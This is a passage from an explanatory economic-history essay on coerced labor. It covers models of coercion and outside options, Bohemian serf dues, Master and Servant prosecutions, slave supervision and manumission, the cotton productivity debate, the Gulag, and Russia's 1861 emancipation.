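| Case | Effort | Force | Wage after success | What the worker gets (*ū* − *g*) | Employer's profit |
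|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output worth 2, outside option 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Outside option only 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.74 | −0.08 | 0.63 |
| Output worth 3 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.21 | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| Force half as costly (*η* = 1) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Output worth only 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0 |

When the outside option falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the worker loses slightly more than 0.3, because the employer also uses more force. A nearby town therefore helps even serfs who never go there, and they gain slightly more than the town adds to the living they could make by leaving.

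When output is worth 3 instead of 2, the worker earns a higher wage after success but is worse off overall, because he or she must work harder under a heavier threat. Coerced workers in this model therefore do worse under a more productive employer, whereas workers in a free labor market usually do better. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a market in slaves harms the slaves, because it moves them to the most productive owners, who use the most force. They also conclude that pay is a poor measure of how much coercion a worker suffers, since high pay and heavy coercion can go together.

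Halving the cost of force more than doubles the amount of force the employer uses, from 0.26 to 0.55. Effort rises much less.

In the last case, the worker's output is worth no more than the living available elsewhere. The employer neither hires nor coerces, and the worker leaves and gets the full value of the outside option. This case is the closest to the situation of people whose work an AI hardly needs. But the worker is safe only because force is expensive. If *η* were 0.1 instead of 2, the employer would do best to use about 1.6 units of force, pay nothing and punish failure, for a profit of about 0.21. The model leaves out the cost of food. If keeping the worker alive cost more than 0.21, the employer would again have no reason to coerce. The model also leaves out land and belongings, which an employer might take from someone whose labor is worthless.

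### Prices against places to go

The puzzle of the Black Death concerns whole economies, in which a shortage of workers changes both the value of output and the outside option. With fewer workers, lords produce less grain and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more. This labor demand effect encourages coercion. But towns and free farms also need workers and offer them more, which discourages coercion through the outside option effect.

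In the equation above, effort depends only on the difference between *V* and *ū*, and force depends on effort. Scarce labor therefore increases coercion if it raises the value of the worker's output by more than it raises the outside option, and reduces coercion if it raises the outside option by more.

Both halves of Europe can start from the second row of the table, with output worth 2, an outside option of 0.2 and force of 0.28. The numbers that follow are invented. In the west, the plague raises the value of output to 2.1, but vacant farms and growing towns raise the outside option to 0.5. The difference between output and the outside option shrinks from 1.8 to 1.6, and force falls to 0.26. In the east, foreign demand for grain raises the value of output to 2.6, while the outside option stays at 0.2. The difference grows to 2.4, and force rises to 0.32. Both workers start at −0.08; the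 western worker's position improves to 0.24, and the eastern worker's worsens to −0.12.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky answer Brenner by suggesting that population fell in eastern Europe while western Europeans were buying a great deal of eastern farm produce, which kept prices high. Eastern towns were also few and weak, so scarce labor did little to improve a serf's alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this explanation plausible but do not measure either effect for the period.

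A serf's outside option also depends on what other lords do, because a runaway may end up in the hands of another coercive employer. In the model this happens with probability *γ*, and the outside option is

*ū* = *ũ* − *γG*/(1 − *γ*),

where *ũ* is what the worker would earn in freedom and *G* is the average force that employers use. If a runaway has an even chance of being caught up in another coercive job, every unit of force that lords use on average takes one unit off everyone's outside option. If the chance is three in four, it takes off three.

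In the second row of the table, an outside option of 0.2 could thus belong to a serf who would earn 0.48 in freedom but has only an even chance of getting there. If escape were certain, the outside option would be 0.48, the lord would use slightly less force (0.26 instead of 0.28), and the serf's position would rise from −0.08 to 0.22. Each lord's guards therefore help hold the neighbors' serfs, and a law that makes lords return one another's runaways helps every lord. Coercion by some employers makes coercion more attractive to others, so the same land, population and technology can support more than one level of coercion.

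Brenner's class power still has a place in this account. Lords who control the courts and the parliament can use force more easily, which lowers *η*, and can have runaways sent back, which raises *γ*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky take both numbers as given and say that a full explanation would need to cover the politics of coercion. They show how the same shortage could lead to opposite outcomes even if lords were equally powerful everywhere, but they do not establish that lords were, and the laws that Bohemian lords obtained after 1450 suggest that power mattered a good deal.

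The model also assumes that employers do not bid for one another's workers. That is realistic for serfs whom the law already ties to an estate, but in Domar's account of Russia, the purpose of serfdom was to end such bidding.

An extension of the model might explain the colonial evidence. If employers have to invest in force before they know whether they will find workers to coerce, plentiful labor encourages coercion because guns and guards are less likely to go unused. A mining company in a densely populated part of Spanish America could expect to use its overseers every day.

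### Labor dues in Bohemian villages

Villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, offer a better test of these ideas than comparisons between countries. The villages shared one legal system, whereas countries with different amounts of land per worker also have different laws and rulers. In 1757 Bohemia's government completed a tax register that recorded the forced labor each village owed. Landlords filed the first reports, commissioners visited every village to check them, and a central commission made further corrections.

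*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie 2017), an earlier version of the study with Edwards, uses the 11,349 villages for which the register gives this information. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labor a week, or about two days per household. Many households also had to bring draft animals. With the animals' work converted into human days, the average village owed 321 days a week. About 16 percent of villages owed no labor, though their people still needed permission to move.

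Klein and Ogilvie in effect compared villages on the same estate, to allow for differences between lords. They also accounted for each village's size, location and distance from towns. Among the three-quarters of villages with less than about 12 hectares per household, those with 10 percent more land per household had 2 to 3.4 percent more forced human labor. For an average village, that is less than one extra day a week. The effect on human and animal labor together was about three times as large, at 5 to 10 percent in over nine-tenths of villages. Serfs could not easily hide an ox, and lords needed animals to haul grain to their breweries and ore to their ironworks.

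The effect weakened as land became more plentiful, and in the 1 percent or so of villages with the most land per household, it disappeared for human labor. Klein and Ogilvie think lords had reached a physical limit there, because families needed nearly all their labor to feed themselves. Bohemian lords also had to relax their demands to attract people after the Thirty Years' War left many farms empty. In 1684, officials in the village of Ludvíkov gave a settler named Gottfriedt Vllrich one more year at a reduced rent and told him he would owe the full dues once the community had filled up again.

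Something else, such as the kind of work a lord needed done, might have affected both land per household and forced labor. To address this, Klein and colleagues matched 5,199 of the villages to a tax register from 1654. They used land per household in 1654 to predict land per household in 1757, then related forced labor to the predicted figures. This removes the influence of anything that arose only after 1654. The effects were somewhat larger. Where land was scarcest, 10 percent more land led to nearly 4 percent more human labor and more than 10 percent more human and animal labor combined.

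These results support Domar's correlation, but they provide little evidence about whether prices or outside options had the stronger effect. Grain prices and town wages depend on conditions across a whole region, and one village's land can hardly change either. The 2017 version nevertheless presented the results as evidence that the labor demand effect outweighed the outside option effect. Klein and colleagues stopped basing their test on that framework because the data needed to measure the two effects separately across countries do not survive.

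Farm size is also a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. A Bohemian household's legal class reflected the size of its holding and determined how much labor it owed. Only the class with the largest holdings had to supply animals. So a village with bigger farms would owe more labor, especially animal labor, even if its lord used no more force than neighboring lords did. To that extent the labor was a rent on land, though the tenants were not free to refuse the terms or leave.

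Bohemia's towns fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation for the east. Prague had about 60,000 people in 1750, and no other town had more than 8,000. According to Klein and Ogilvie's 2018 summary of their study on the economics site VoxEU, only 3 to 4 percent of people in the Habsburg Empire, which included Bohemia, lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 17 to 19 percent in European societies without serfdom. A serf needed the lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and the state required lords to return one another's runaways.

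Distance to a town made almost no difference to how much labor a village owed. The one clear association was contrary to what Postan would expect, since villages closer to the larger towns outside their lord's estate owed more. Klein and colleagues do not claim that the towns caused this, but they offer a likely reason. Towns bought the lords' beer, grain and cloth, which made serf labor more valuable, while townspeople used their legal privileges to keep serfs out of their trades. Towns weaken serfdom only if they let serfs in, and Bohemia had too few strong towns to show whether strong towns would have weakened it there.

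### Prosecuting workers who quit

Industrial Britain had the large towns that Bohemia lacked, but its employers still used the criminal law to keep workers. Under Master and Servant law, a worker who broke an employment contract could go to prison. These workers had agreed to their jobs, but like indentured servants they could not leave before the contract ended. Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875.

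Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, studied how prosecutions responded when textile, iron and coal prices changed for reasons outside local employers' control. Prosecutions increased when prices rose and employers in those industries wanted more labor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an early version of the study as evidence for the labor demand effect.

But a boom also brings better offers from other employers, which gives more workers a reason to walk out. Some of the increase in prosecutions may therefore reflect more broken contracts rather than a greater readiness to punish each one. Either way, employers did not give up on force when workers had better alternatives, though they would have if the outside option effect had been the stronger one. Force was cheap for employers because the courts and prisons already existed and the public paid most of the cost.

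Naidu and Yuchtman also found that after 1875 wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, which suggests that the law had held pay down there. Wages also began to respond more strongly to changes in the demand for labor. The law may therefore have kept wages steadier as well as lower, so some workers may have lost a degree of security when the threat of prison ended.

The evidence on booms is less secure than it first appeared. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the study's regression tables and then varied the methods. The results held up in half of their checks, and the test statistics were on average 74 percent as large as in the original. The results were particularly sensitive to comparing Master and Servant cases with prosecutions for other offenses, and to allowing for events that affected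 a whole region in a given year. Some of the apparent effect of booms may therefore come from changes in how busy the courts were, or from regional conditions unrelated to the price of coal or cloth.

After emancipation in 1838, planters in Britain's Caribbean sugar colonies could no longer own workers, but they could use their political power to evict smallholders and jail people for leaving work, which made it harder to live without a plantation job. The economists Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler studied 14 colonies from 1838 to 1913, when the world price of sugar fell steeply. The falling price made plantation labor less valuable, which would have lowered wages on its own. Where sugar grew well, the planters stayed in control and wages fell with the price. Where the land was poorly suited to sugar, the planters lost much of their power, the colonies jailed fewer people,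 and wages rose.

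## Effort, supervision and the kind of work

The employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can see whether a job succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. Real masters had the same difficulty, and it was worse in some jobs than in others. An overseer can tell at a glance whether a gang has hoed a field, but he may not learn for years whether they pruned the vines properly. Adam Smith's claim that slaves do as little work as they can therefore fits jobs like pruning much better than jobs like hoeing.

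### Why a forced worker may produce more

Free workers do not work as hard as they can. They stop when another hour's pay is worth less to them than rest, and many give up some income for an easier pace or a healthier place. An owner gains nothing from a slave's comfort, and Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, argues that a profit-seeking owner will push a slave until the output from another hour of work is worth no more than the extra food it requires.

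Suppose a tenth hour of work adds 3 units of output, an eleventh adds 2 and a twelfth adds 1, and each extra hour requires 1 unit of food. A free worker might choose to go home after nine hours, but a slave owner would demand eleven, since the twelfth hour adds no more than the food it requires. If supervision cost nothing, a slave would always produce more than an equally able free worker, and would also eat more. Barzel compares an owner who starved slaves to a truck owner who withheld gasoline.

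Slaves have good reason to hide how much work they can do, and supervising them costs money. Owners spend on overseers only while the extra work is worth more than the overseers cost, so some shirking always remains. In many jobs supervision costs more than the extra output is worth, so owners do better to hire free workers. Barzel concludes that slavery lasted only in activities where it was more productive than free labor. High output on slave plantations is therefore weak evidence about what force would achieve in other jobs, because owners had already moved slaves into the work that suited force best.

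### Fear and careful work

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes work that depends mostly on effort, such as digging, hauling and cutting cane, from work that depends more on care, such as pruning, tending animals and making tools. The threat of pain can make people exert themselves, but it also makes them anxious and angry, which may help them lift a load but hinders close attention. Resentful workers can also do damage on purpose. Rewards are therefore usually more effective for careful work.

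Some of Fenoaltea's psychological evidence is shaky, such as the claim that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, which later military historians have disputed. His evidence from mines is better. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men who cut it from the seam were free. Many slave miners in the Chocó region of Colombia gained their freedom, which fits the same pattern because they recovered gold from loose deposits. Unlike most mining, which is heavy work, this takes more care than strength.

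The damage a careless worker could do also varied by crop. Fenoaltea estimates that the buildings, animals, equipment and other vulnerable capital on farms in the American South came to about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. An angry worker could do much more damage in a Roman vineyard. The Roman writer Columella's figures put the cost of improvements on one *iugerum* of vines (about a quarter of a hectare) at the price of an ordinary slave. One slave could tend five *iugera*, so he was in charge of vines worth about five times his own price.

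The distinction does not settle Domar's puzzle about why farmers in the American North used so few slaves. Barzel points to the long northern winters, when a slave still had to be fed but could do little work in the fields or by lamplight. Fenoaltea answers that the mills of Lancashire, which is farther north, ran in the dark before they had gas or electric light. He also notes that large estates elsewhere often grew grain with supervised workers. A simpler reason is that once slave imports had stopped, slavery could last in the North only where a slave earned the owner as much as in the cotton South. Otherwise the owner gained more by selling the slave to a Southern planter.

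### What an overseer can see

A master can watch people while they work or inspect what they have done. Watching requires someone to be there all the time. Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist who toured the South in the 1850s, saw slaves at one end of a line stop working whenever the overseer rode toward the other end. Inspection takes less time because it can wait until evening, but it works only if the result shows how well the person worked.

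Barzel takes an example of both methods from Olmsted. A rice planter usually gave each woman a marked section of field to burn clear of weeds in a day. After heavy rain made some sections much harder to clear than others, the planter could no longer set a fair task, so he had the women work by the day under a driver. They burned the ground thoroughly but covered no more than a quarter of the usual area.

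Setting daily tasks creates another problem, which economists call the ratchet effect. If the planter gives stronger workers bigger tasks, workers hold back to avoid being given more. Barzel thinks this explains why many planters set the same task for everyone of a given grade, such as "full hand" or "half hand." Strong workers could then finish by two in the afternoon and have the rest of the day to themselves. Planters held weaker workers to the same task because excusing them would have encouraged everyone else to plead weakness. Some of these workers worked themselves to death. Barzel considers this consistent with a cold pursuit of profit, even though the person who died was a valuable asset to the planter.

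How well a threat works can be put in numbers. Suppose taking care over a job costs the worker *c* in trouble. The master punishes a careless worker with probability *p* and, by mistake, a careful one with probability *q*. A punishment of size *F* makes care worthwhile only if

(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *c*.

The figures below are invented, with *c* set at 1.

| | Hoeing | Grafting vines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careless worker is punished | 90% | 40% |
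| Chance that a careful worker is punished | 10% | 30% |
| Smallest punishment that works | 1.25 | 10 |
| Average punishment of a careful worker | 0.125 | 3 |

A careful hoer is seldom punished. Many grafts fail even when the grafter is careful, so the master has to threaten grafters with eight times as much punishment as hoers, and a careful grafter suffers 24 times as much undeserved punishment as a careful hoer. A bonus for success would also have to be 10, and the master would sometimes pay it to careless workers who got lucky. But that would only waste money, while punishing careful grafters would leave valuable vines in the hands of frightened and vengeful people.

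A free worker would refuse a job that involved beatings or demand higher pay for it, so inflicting pain costs the employer money. *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990) makes a similar point with a model in which employers inflict pain on workers who are poor, in the sense of having bad alternatives. Chwe uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child laborers but not adults.

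Armed groups face the same choice. *The Economics of Child Soldiering* (Blattman 2010) describes a model of rebel recruitment in which able people know they have good alternatives and run away if a commander coerces them, so only less able recruits stay under threat. In the model, the commander would always prefer to pay able recruits if punishing people cost as much as rewarding them, so coercion is worthwhile only when punishment is relatively cheap.

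### Why masters paid slaves

Many masters paid the people they owned. Slaves in skilled trades received money, better food, time of their own and sometimes the chance to buy their freedom. When an owner freed a slave, historians call it manumission.

In 1975, the economist Ronald Findlay modeled how a master gets work out of a slave by supervising closely or by letting the slave keep part of the earnings. A larger share makes the slave work better, but it also lets the slave save enough to buy freedom sooner. The master looks for the combination of supervision and shared earnings that brings in the most over time.

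Suppose a potter produces goods worth 60 a year under close watch, and costs 15 to keep and 20 to supervise. The owner clears 25 a year, so at an interest rate of 10 percent he could sell the potter for about 250. Instead, he lets the potter run his own workshop for a fixed fee of 40 a year. The potter now earns 70, pays the fee, spends 15 on his keep and saves 15. After 17 years he can buy his freedom for 250. At the start of the arrangement, the fees and the final payment are worth about 370 to the owner, nearly 50 percent more than the potter's market price. The owner can then use the 250 to buy another potter and repeat the arrangement.

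The potter has to trust the owner, who could take the savings and refuse to free him. Gauthier (2025), in *Incentives and the Economics of Freedom*, studies how ancient Greek masters dealt with this problem. Many agreements included *paramone*, a duty to go on serving the former master after manumission. In Gauthier's model, this duty removes the master's financial reason to seize everything the slave has saved. Greek slaves also paid well above recorded sale prices for their freedom. Gauthier explains the high prices as a way to identify able slaves, since only a productive slave could raise so much.

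Roman slaves usually paid for their freedom from the *peculium*, property that the master legally owned but the slave managed. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, finds that slaves could apparently meet the conditions set for their release within years rather than decades, though the evidence is scarce. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, argues that manumission was frequent enough to give slaves a reason to cooperate, which made them part of a working labor market. His argument fits enslaved clerks and craftsmen in cities far better than slaves on large farms.

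In cities in the American South, some skilled slaves "hired their own time." They found their own customers, paid the owner a fixed sum and kept the rest. Barzel repeats a story from Olmsted about an estate's executor who thought one slave ought to earn $150 a year. The man brought in $18 and had $45 in medical bills. After trying everything else, the executor offered to free him for about $400. The man soon raised the money by working overtime in a tobacco factory, with some help from a free brother in Philadelphia.

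He may have been both tired of slavery and made ill by it, but the story also shows why some owners refused to sell slaves their freedom at all. A slave who hopes to buy his freedom has a reason to appear nearly worthless until the price is settled. An archdeacon in Barbados gave this as a reason for resisting self-purchase.

The best price evidence comes from Louisiana. Cole's *Capitalism and Freedom* uses about 4,000 manumission records and 100,000 slave records from archives in the United States, France and Spain. Until 1803, Spanish law allowed slaves to buy themselves at an assessed price, even if the owner objected. Under this system, called *coartación*, slaves paid about the same price for freedom as a buyer would have paid for a similar slave. After the United States took over and abolished the right, they paid 17 to 20 percent more, and manumissions fell by about two-thirds relative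 to slave sales. The price increase could be due to chance, since an increase at least that large appeared about 7 percent of the time when Cole assigned the "American" years at random.

New Orleans produced 57 percent of the slave records but 81 percent of the self-purchases, as one would expect if rewards suited urban trades. But much manumission was not an incentive. Owners freed most people without payment, and many of those they freed were probably their own children. Among the cases with a known reason, about half mentioned good service.

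Cole also challenges Fenoaltea's explanation for why manumission was so rare in America. Fenoaltea holds that force was so effective in plantation work that a freed field hand could never earn enough to compensate the owner. He traced two supposed cases of self-purchase on plantations to a single man, John McDonogh, whose slaves were skilled builders and brickmakers. McDonogh once refused $5,000 for a man to whom he had promised freedom for $600, so he seems to have acted more from charity than for profit.

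However, the kind of work cannot explain why owners so rarely freed skilled slaves and domestic servants. Six states banned manumission, which suggests that some owners wanted to use it. Cole points to racism, fear of revolt, and a belief that the presence of free Black people would lead slaves to expect freedom and work less. Barzel adds that large free Black communities would have made it much easier for slaves to escape. Manumission could benefit one owner but make slavery harder for the others to maintain, so slaveholders used the law to prevent it.

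### The dispute over cotton

The sharpest disagreement about slave productivity concerns American cotton. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman rejected the traditional view that slavery was unprofitable, dying and inefficient. They found that Southern slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than free Southern farms, and that slave plantations in the newer Southern states were 53 percent more efficient than free Northern farms.

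They measured efficiency with an index of total factor productivity, or output relative to all the inputs used. In the form that San José State University gives, it is

*G* = (*Q*/*L*)<sup>α</sup>(*Q*/*K*)<sup>β</sup>(*Q*/*T*)<sup>γ</sup>,

where *Q* is output, *L* is labor, *K* is capital and *T* is land. The exponents reflect each input's share of costs, and Fogel and Engerman put labor's share at 0.58. Parman (2012), in *American Economic History*, gives the results by size of farm, with Northern farms set at 100.

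| Region | No slaves | 1 to 15 slaves | 16 to 50 slaves | 51 or more slaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old South | 98.4 | 103.3 | 124.9 | 135.1 |
| New South | 112.7 | 127.2 | 176.1 | 154.7 |

Fogel and Engerman credited the gang system for the productivity of slave plantations. The National Humanities Center says planters divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could watch closely, and field hands worked in lockstep under a driver with a whip. Fogel compared the gangs to an assembly line. He ranked the system as an advance alongside the blast furnace and electricity, according to *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode.

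The figures partly support this. Farms with 15 slaves or fewer, which were generally too small for gangs, were only 5 to 13 percent ahead of free farms in the same region, while those with 16 to 50 slaves were 27 to 56 percent ahead. But in the New South the largest plantations did worse than the medium-sized ones, which is not what we would expect from economies of scale alone. Free farms in the New South, which had no slaves, also outperformed Northern farms by nearly 13 percent, so location and crops must account for some of the difference.

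Critics argued that if the index counts workers instead of the amount of work they do, longer hours and harder driving appear as efficiency. With labor's share at 0.58, a 28 percent advantage would vanish if each slave did about 50 percent more work than a free worker. Barzel shows that counting workers could also create false economies of scale, because slaves did a larger share of the work on bigger farms. If a slave worked twice as hard as a free person, the index would overstate productivity by 6 percent on farms with up to 10 people and by 47 percent on those with more than 100.

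Paul David and Peter Temin, among others, argued that slaves produced more because they worked more. Fogel and the economist John Olson replied that slaves worked fewer hours a year than free Northern farmers. Barzel had reservations about their data, which mixed observations on slaves and free people. If Fogel and Olson were right, the extra output must have come from a more intense pace. Fogel later estimated that a slave produced as much in about 35 minutes as a free farmer did in an hour. Barzel called the special quality of plantation labor "simply 'slave quality.'" If slaves did work at the pace Fogel estimated, that would confirm that force can extract a great deal of work, but "efficient" would be an odd word for the result.

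Gavin Wright, another economic historian, objected that the index favored large plantations because of the crops they grew. It valued output at market prices, and large plantations devoted more of their land to cotton, while small farmers grew food for their families first. The 1860 census also recorded an exceptionally good cotton harvest at a time of strong demand. Plantations would therefore have scored well that year even if their workers were no better at growing any particular crop. The New York Review of Books also criticized Fogel and Engerman for testing a single year. It added that Domar, who devised this version of the index, had been wary enough of it to call it merely the "Residual."

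According to Econlib, the critics at least dampened the book's bolder claims, and Fogel restated his case in *Without Consent or Contract* in 1989. Most of the profession still accepted the central finding. In a 1995 survey of members of the Economic History Association, 72 percent of economists and 65 percent of historians generally agreed that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free agriculture.

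Nobody can compare slave gangs with free gangs, because planters could not recruit free ones. Gang work was productive enough to pay well, but people who could refuse it did, and no large Southern farm relied on free wage labor. So the higher output of the gangs cannot be separated from the force that kept people in them. Nor does it show that free workers were lazier, only that avoiding gang work was worth more to them than the wages planters would pay.

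People hoed in gangs but picked cotton separately, and each person's cotton was weighed at the end of the day. In 2008 Olmstead and Rhode used records of these weights from 142 plantations to show that the average amount a person picked per day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, or 2.3 percent a year. They attributed most of the increase to new varieties of cotton, many bred from Mexican seed, whose bolls were larger and easier to pick.

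The historian Edward Baptist argued instead, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), that the increase came mainly from torture. In his account, planters used the nightly weighing to set a quota for each picker, whipped those who fell short and raised the quota when they met it, so terrified people had to find faster ways to pick.

Olmstead and Rhode replied in 2018 that Baptist had misused their evidence. The amount a person picked rose and fell a great deal over a season as the bolls opened and then thinned out, which does not look like a steadily rising quota. Picking rates for Sea Island cotton, a long-fibered type grown on the coast, rose little over the period, although planters there could also whip workers.

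The Sea Island comparison is hard for Baptist to answer. Planters whipped people in both 1801 and 1862, so violence can explain a fourfold increase in picking only if it became far more effective, and only where the seed also improved. Better seed probably explains most of the growth, but violence still mattered. Because the new bolls were easier to pick, people could have picked the same amount and gone home early. Planters instead used force to keep them in the fields and took the extra cotton, so the pickers got very little from the better seed.

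### Prisoners of the Soviet state

The Soviet Gulag, the labor camp system that expanded under Joseph Stalin from about 1930, used forced labor for many kinds of work. Prisoners dug canals, cut timber, mined gold and nickel, built cities and, in a few special prisons, designed aircraft. The state that held them did not have to buy them and could set its own laws.

The archival studies that Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev collected in *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003) suggest that a prisoner in the Soviet camps typically produced roughly half as much as a free worker. The figure is approximate because prisoners and managers padded their output reports, a practice so common that the camps had a slang word for it, *tufta*. Poor motivation was only one cause of the low output. Camp officials also tied rations to output, so prisoners who fell behind received less food and grew weaker. More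 than a fifth of the camps' prisoners died in 1942 alone. A planter would have lost money when a slave he had bought died, but a camp commander could expect the police to send replacements.

Guards were a further expense. By the early 1950s the camps employed about one guard for every ten prisoners, besides the officials who ran them. Domar's test shows how hard it was for prison labor to be more profitable than free labor. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, leaving the state 40. A prisoner who produces 50 leaves the state more only if food, housing and guarding together cost less than 10.

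Free workers would go to the Arctic only for much higher pay. If a free worker produced 100 and was paid 95, the state would keep just 5. It would keep more from a prisoner who produced only 50, as long as he cost less than 45. This helps explain why the state sent prisoners to places like the nickel works at Norilsk, above the Arctic Circle, though it does not show that a city or railway there was worth building.

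In the 1930s, Soviet camp officials gave prisoners who exceeded their targets credits that shortened their sentences. Stalin objected in 1938 that the camps were losing their best workers, and the government abolished the credits the next year. A camp received nothing for releasing a good worker early, whereas a slaveholder who sold a craftsman his freedom could use the money to buy another. After the war the government gradually restored the credits because the threat of punishment had not produced enough work. In 1950 it introduced wages in most camps, while still paying guards to hold the prisoners.

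The camps' earnings no longer covered their costs, and the state budget made up the difference. In March 1953, within weeks of Stalin's death, the security chief Lavrenty Beria canceled many of the largest construction projects and transferred the camps' industries to civilian ministries. An amnesty freed about 1.2 million of the roughly 2.5 million prisoners. Beria justified the amnesty partly on security grounds, counting only about 221,000 of the prisoners as especially dangerous. But his speed in giving up the workforce suggests he did not think it was worth keeping.

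The Gulag's failure is weaker evidence against forced labor in general than it seems. Stalin's police arrested people for political reasons and then looked for work for them to do, so a biologist might end up felling trees. A master choosing workers for profit would have done better. But the Soviet state had as much power over its workers as any master in modern times, and it still had to offer wages and early release.

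### Which jobs favor payment

Scheidel (2005), comparing ancient and modern slavery, argues that slavery's success depended on the kind of work and the incentives masters used, along with a society's values. The evidence above supports the first part of that claim. Payment works better than coercion when quality matters more than quantity, when mistakes take a long time to appear, and when an angry worker can destroy something expensive. It also helps when workers know more than the employer about how much they could achieve, because workers who expect only a higher quota will hide what they can do.

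Most of these advantages exist because the employer cannot see everything. In the table on hoeing and grafting, better observation would make the master more likely to catch a careless grafter and less likely to punish a careful one. With perfect observation, the smallest effective threat would fall from 10 to 1, and the master would never punish careful workers. He could then control skilled work almost as easily as hoeing.

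The wheat farm from the opening section illustrates the effect on profit. A free worker there left the landowner a surplus of 15 bushels, and a coerced worker left 12. Suppose cheap surveillance cuts the cost of guarding from 5 bushels to 1.

| | Output | Cost of the worker | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Coerced worker with an overseer | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Same output, cheap surveillance | 32 | 16 | 16 |
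| Less shirking, cheap surveillance | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Careful work spoiled by fear, cheap surveillance | 28 | 16 | 12 |

Cheaper guarding makes coercion more profitable even if the worker does no more than before. If surveillance also prevents most shirking, coercion is easily more profitable than free labor. Employers of free workers would also save on supervision, but they would save less because their workers already have some reason to do the job and no reason to escape.

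Payment would survive in the kind of work shown in the last row, because cameras can record what people do but can't make frightened people think clearly or reveal an idea that a worker keeps quiet about. Close monitoring can also backfire. IZA World of Labor's *Fairness and motivation* reports that many workers are trustworthy without it and react badly to being controlled, and that unfair treatment can lead to shirking or sabotage. Complete surveillance would catch much of the sabotage, but it could not restore the effort those workers had been giving voluntarily.

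## What freedom did to output, and why owners resisted it

The effect of freedom on output is easiest to see where a government freed millions of forced workers at once, as Russia did in 1861 and the United States did in 1865. Measured grain yields and factory output rose in the Russian provinces that had the most serfs, but measured farm output in the American South fell by about a third.

### Russia after 1861

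In 1858 private landlords owned about 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia. Most other country people were state peasants or free farm workers, whose taxes and rents followed fixed rules. The share of serfs ranged from almost zero in the northern province of Arkhangelsk to 83 percent in Mogilev, in what is now Belarus. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, used this variation to measure how freedom affected output. If freedom raised output, it should have grown faster after abolition in 1861 in provinces with many serfs than in provinces with few.

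The comparison covers 46 provinces over the nineteenth century. A longer draft of the study, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), gives the equation:

*Y*<sub>it</sub> = α(*S*<sub>i</sub> × *A*<sub>t</sub>) + *m*<sub>i</sub> + *n*<sub>t</sub> + *d*<sub>i</sub>*t* + controls + error.

*Y* is the outcome in province *i* and year *t*, such as the grain yield. *S* is the share of serfs in the rural population in 1858, and *A* is 0 before emancipation and 1 afterward. The next three terms allow for lasting differences between provinces, for good and bad years that affected the whole empire, and for each province's own long-run trend. α is then the extra change after 1861 in a province where all rural people had been serfs, compared with a province that had no serfs. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

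In the draft, α for grain was about 1.28. Russian farmers in 1858 harvested 3.5 grains for each grain they sowed. Serfs made up 45 percent of the rural population in an average province, so abolition added 0.45 × 1.28 = 0.58 grains per grain sown, or 16.5 percent. Yields across the empire were otherwise rising by only about 4 percent a decade.

Most of the published figures are a little lower than the draft's. The journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, lists them in a 2018 summary, *This land is my land*.

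| Effect of abolition | 2018 article | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | +16% | +16.5% |
| Industry | +37% | +39% in the results, +48% in the introduction |
| Height of men born to former serfs | +0.78 cm | +1.35 cm |
| GDP | +17.7% | +18% |

The comparison would mislead if serf provinces had been about to improve anyway, but Markevich and Zhuravskaya found no sign that they were catching up before 1861. They also tested the result using the estates that Catherine the Great confiscated from the Orthodox Church in 1764, when she turned the church's serfs into state peasants. To avoid a quarrel with the church, the crown seldom gave these lands to nobles afterward, so provinces where monasteries had once owned many serfs had fewer private serfs in 1858. Monasteries had acquired most of their land before serfdom existed, and their location is unlikely to have affected how farming changed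 after 1861. When Markevich and Zhuravskaya used only the differences in serfdom left by the church estates, the estimated gain in yields was somewhat larger.

The evidence on height comes from army conscripts, whom officials measured at about age 21. Adult height depends heavily on nutrition before birth and in the first three years of life. Men born just after emancipation were taller, as we would expect if they and their mothers ate better. The draft estimates a gain of 1.35 centimeters, which it equates to a 37 percent rise in income, using the relationship between height and income in nineteenth-century Europe. With the published estimate of 0.78 centimeters, the same conversion gives about 21 percent. Some of this gain may have come from landlords taking less rather than from larger harvests.

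The industrial estimate is the least reliable of the three. It relies on only eight years of data, and in the draft the effect ranges from a 39 percent increase to more than a tripling, depending on the method. Markevich and Zhuravskaya think the larger figure describes provinces where nobles had especially wanted land, so serfdom had kept more workers out of industry.

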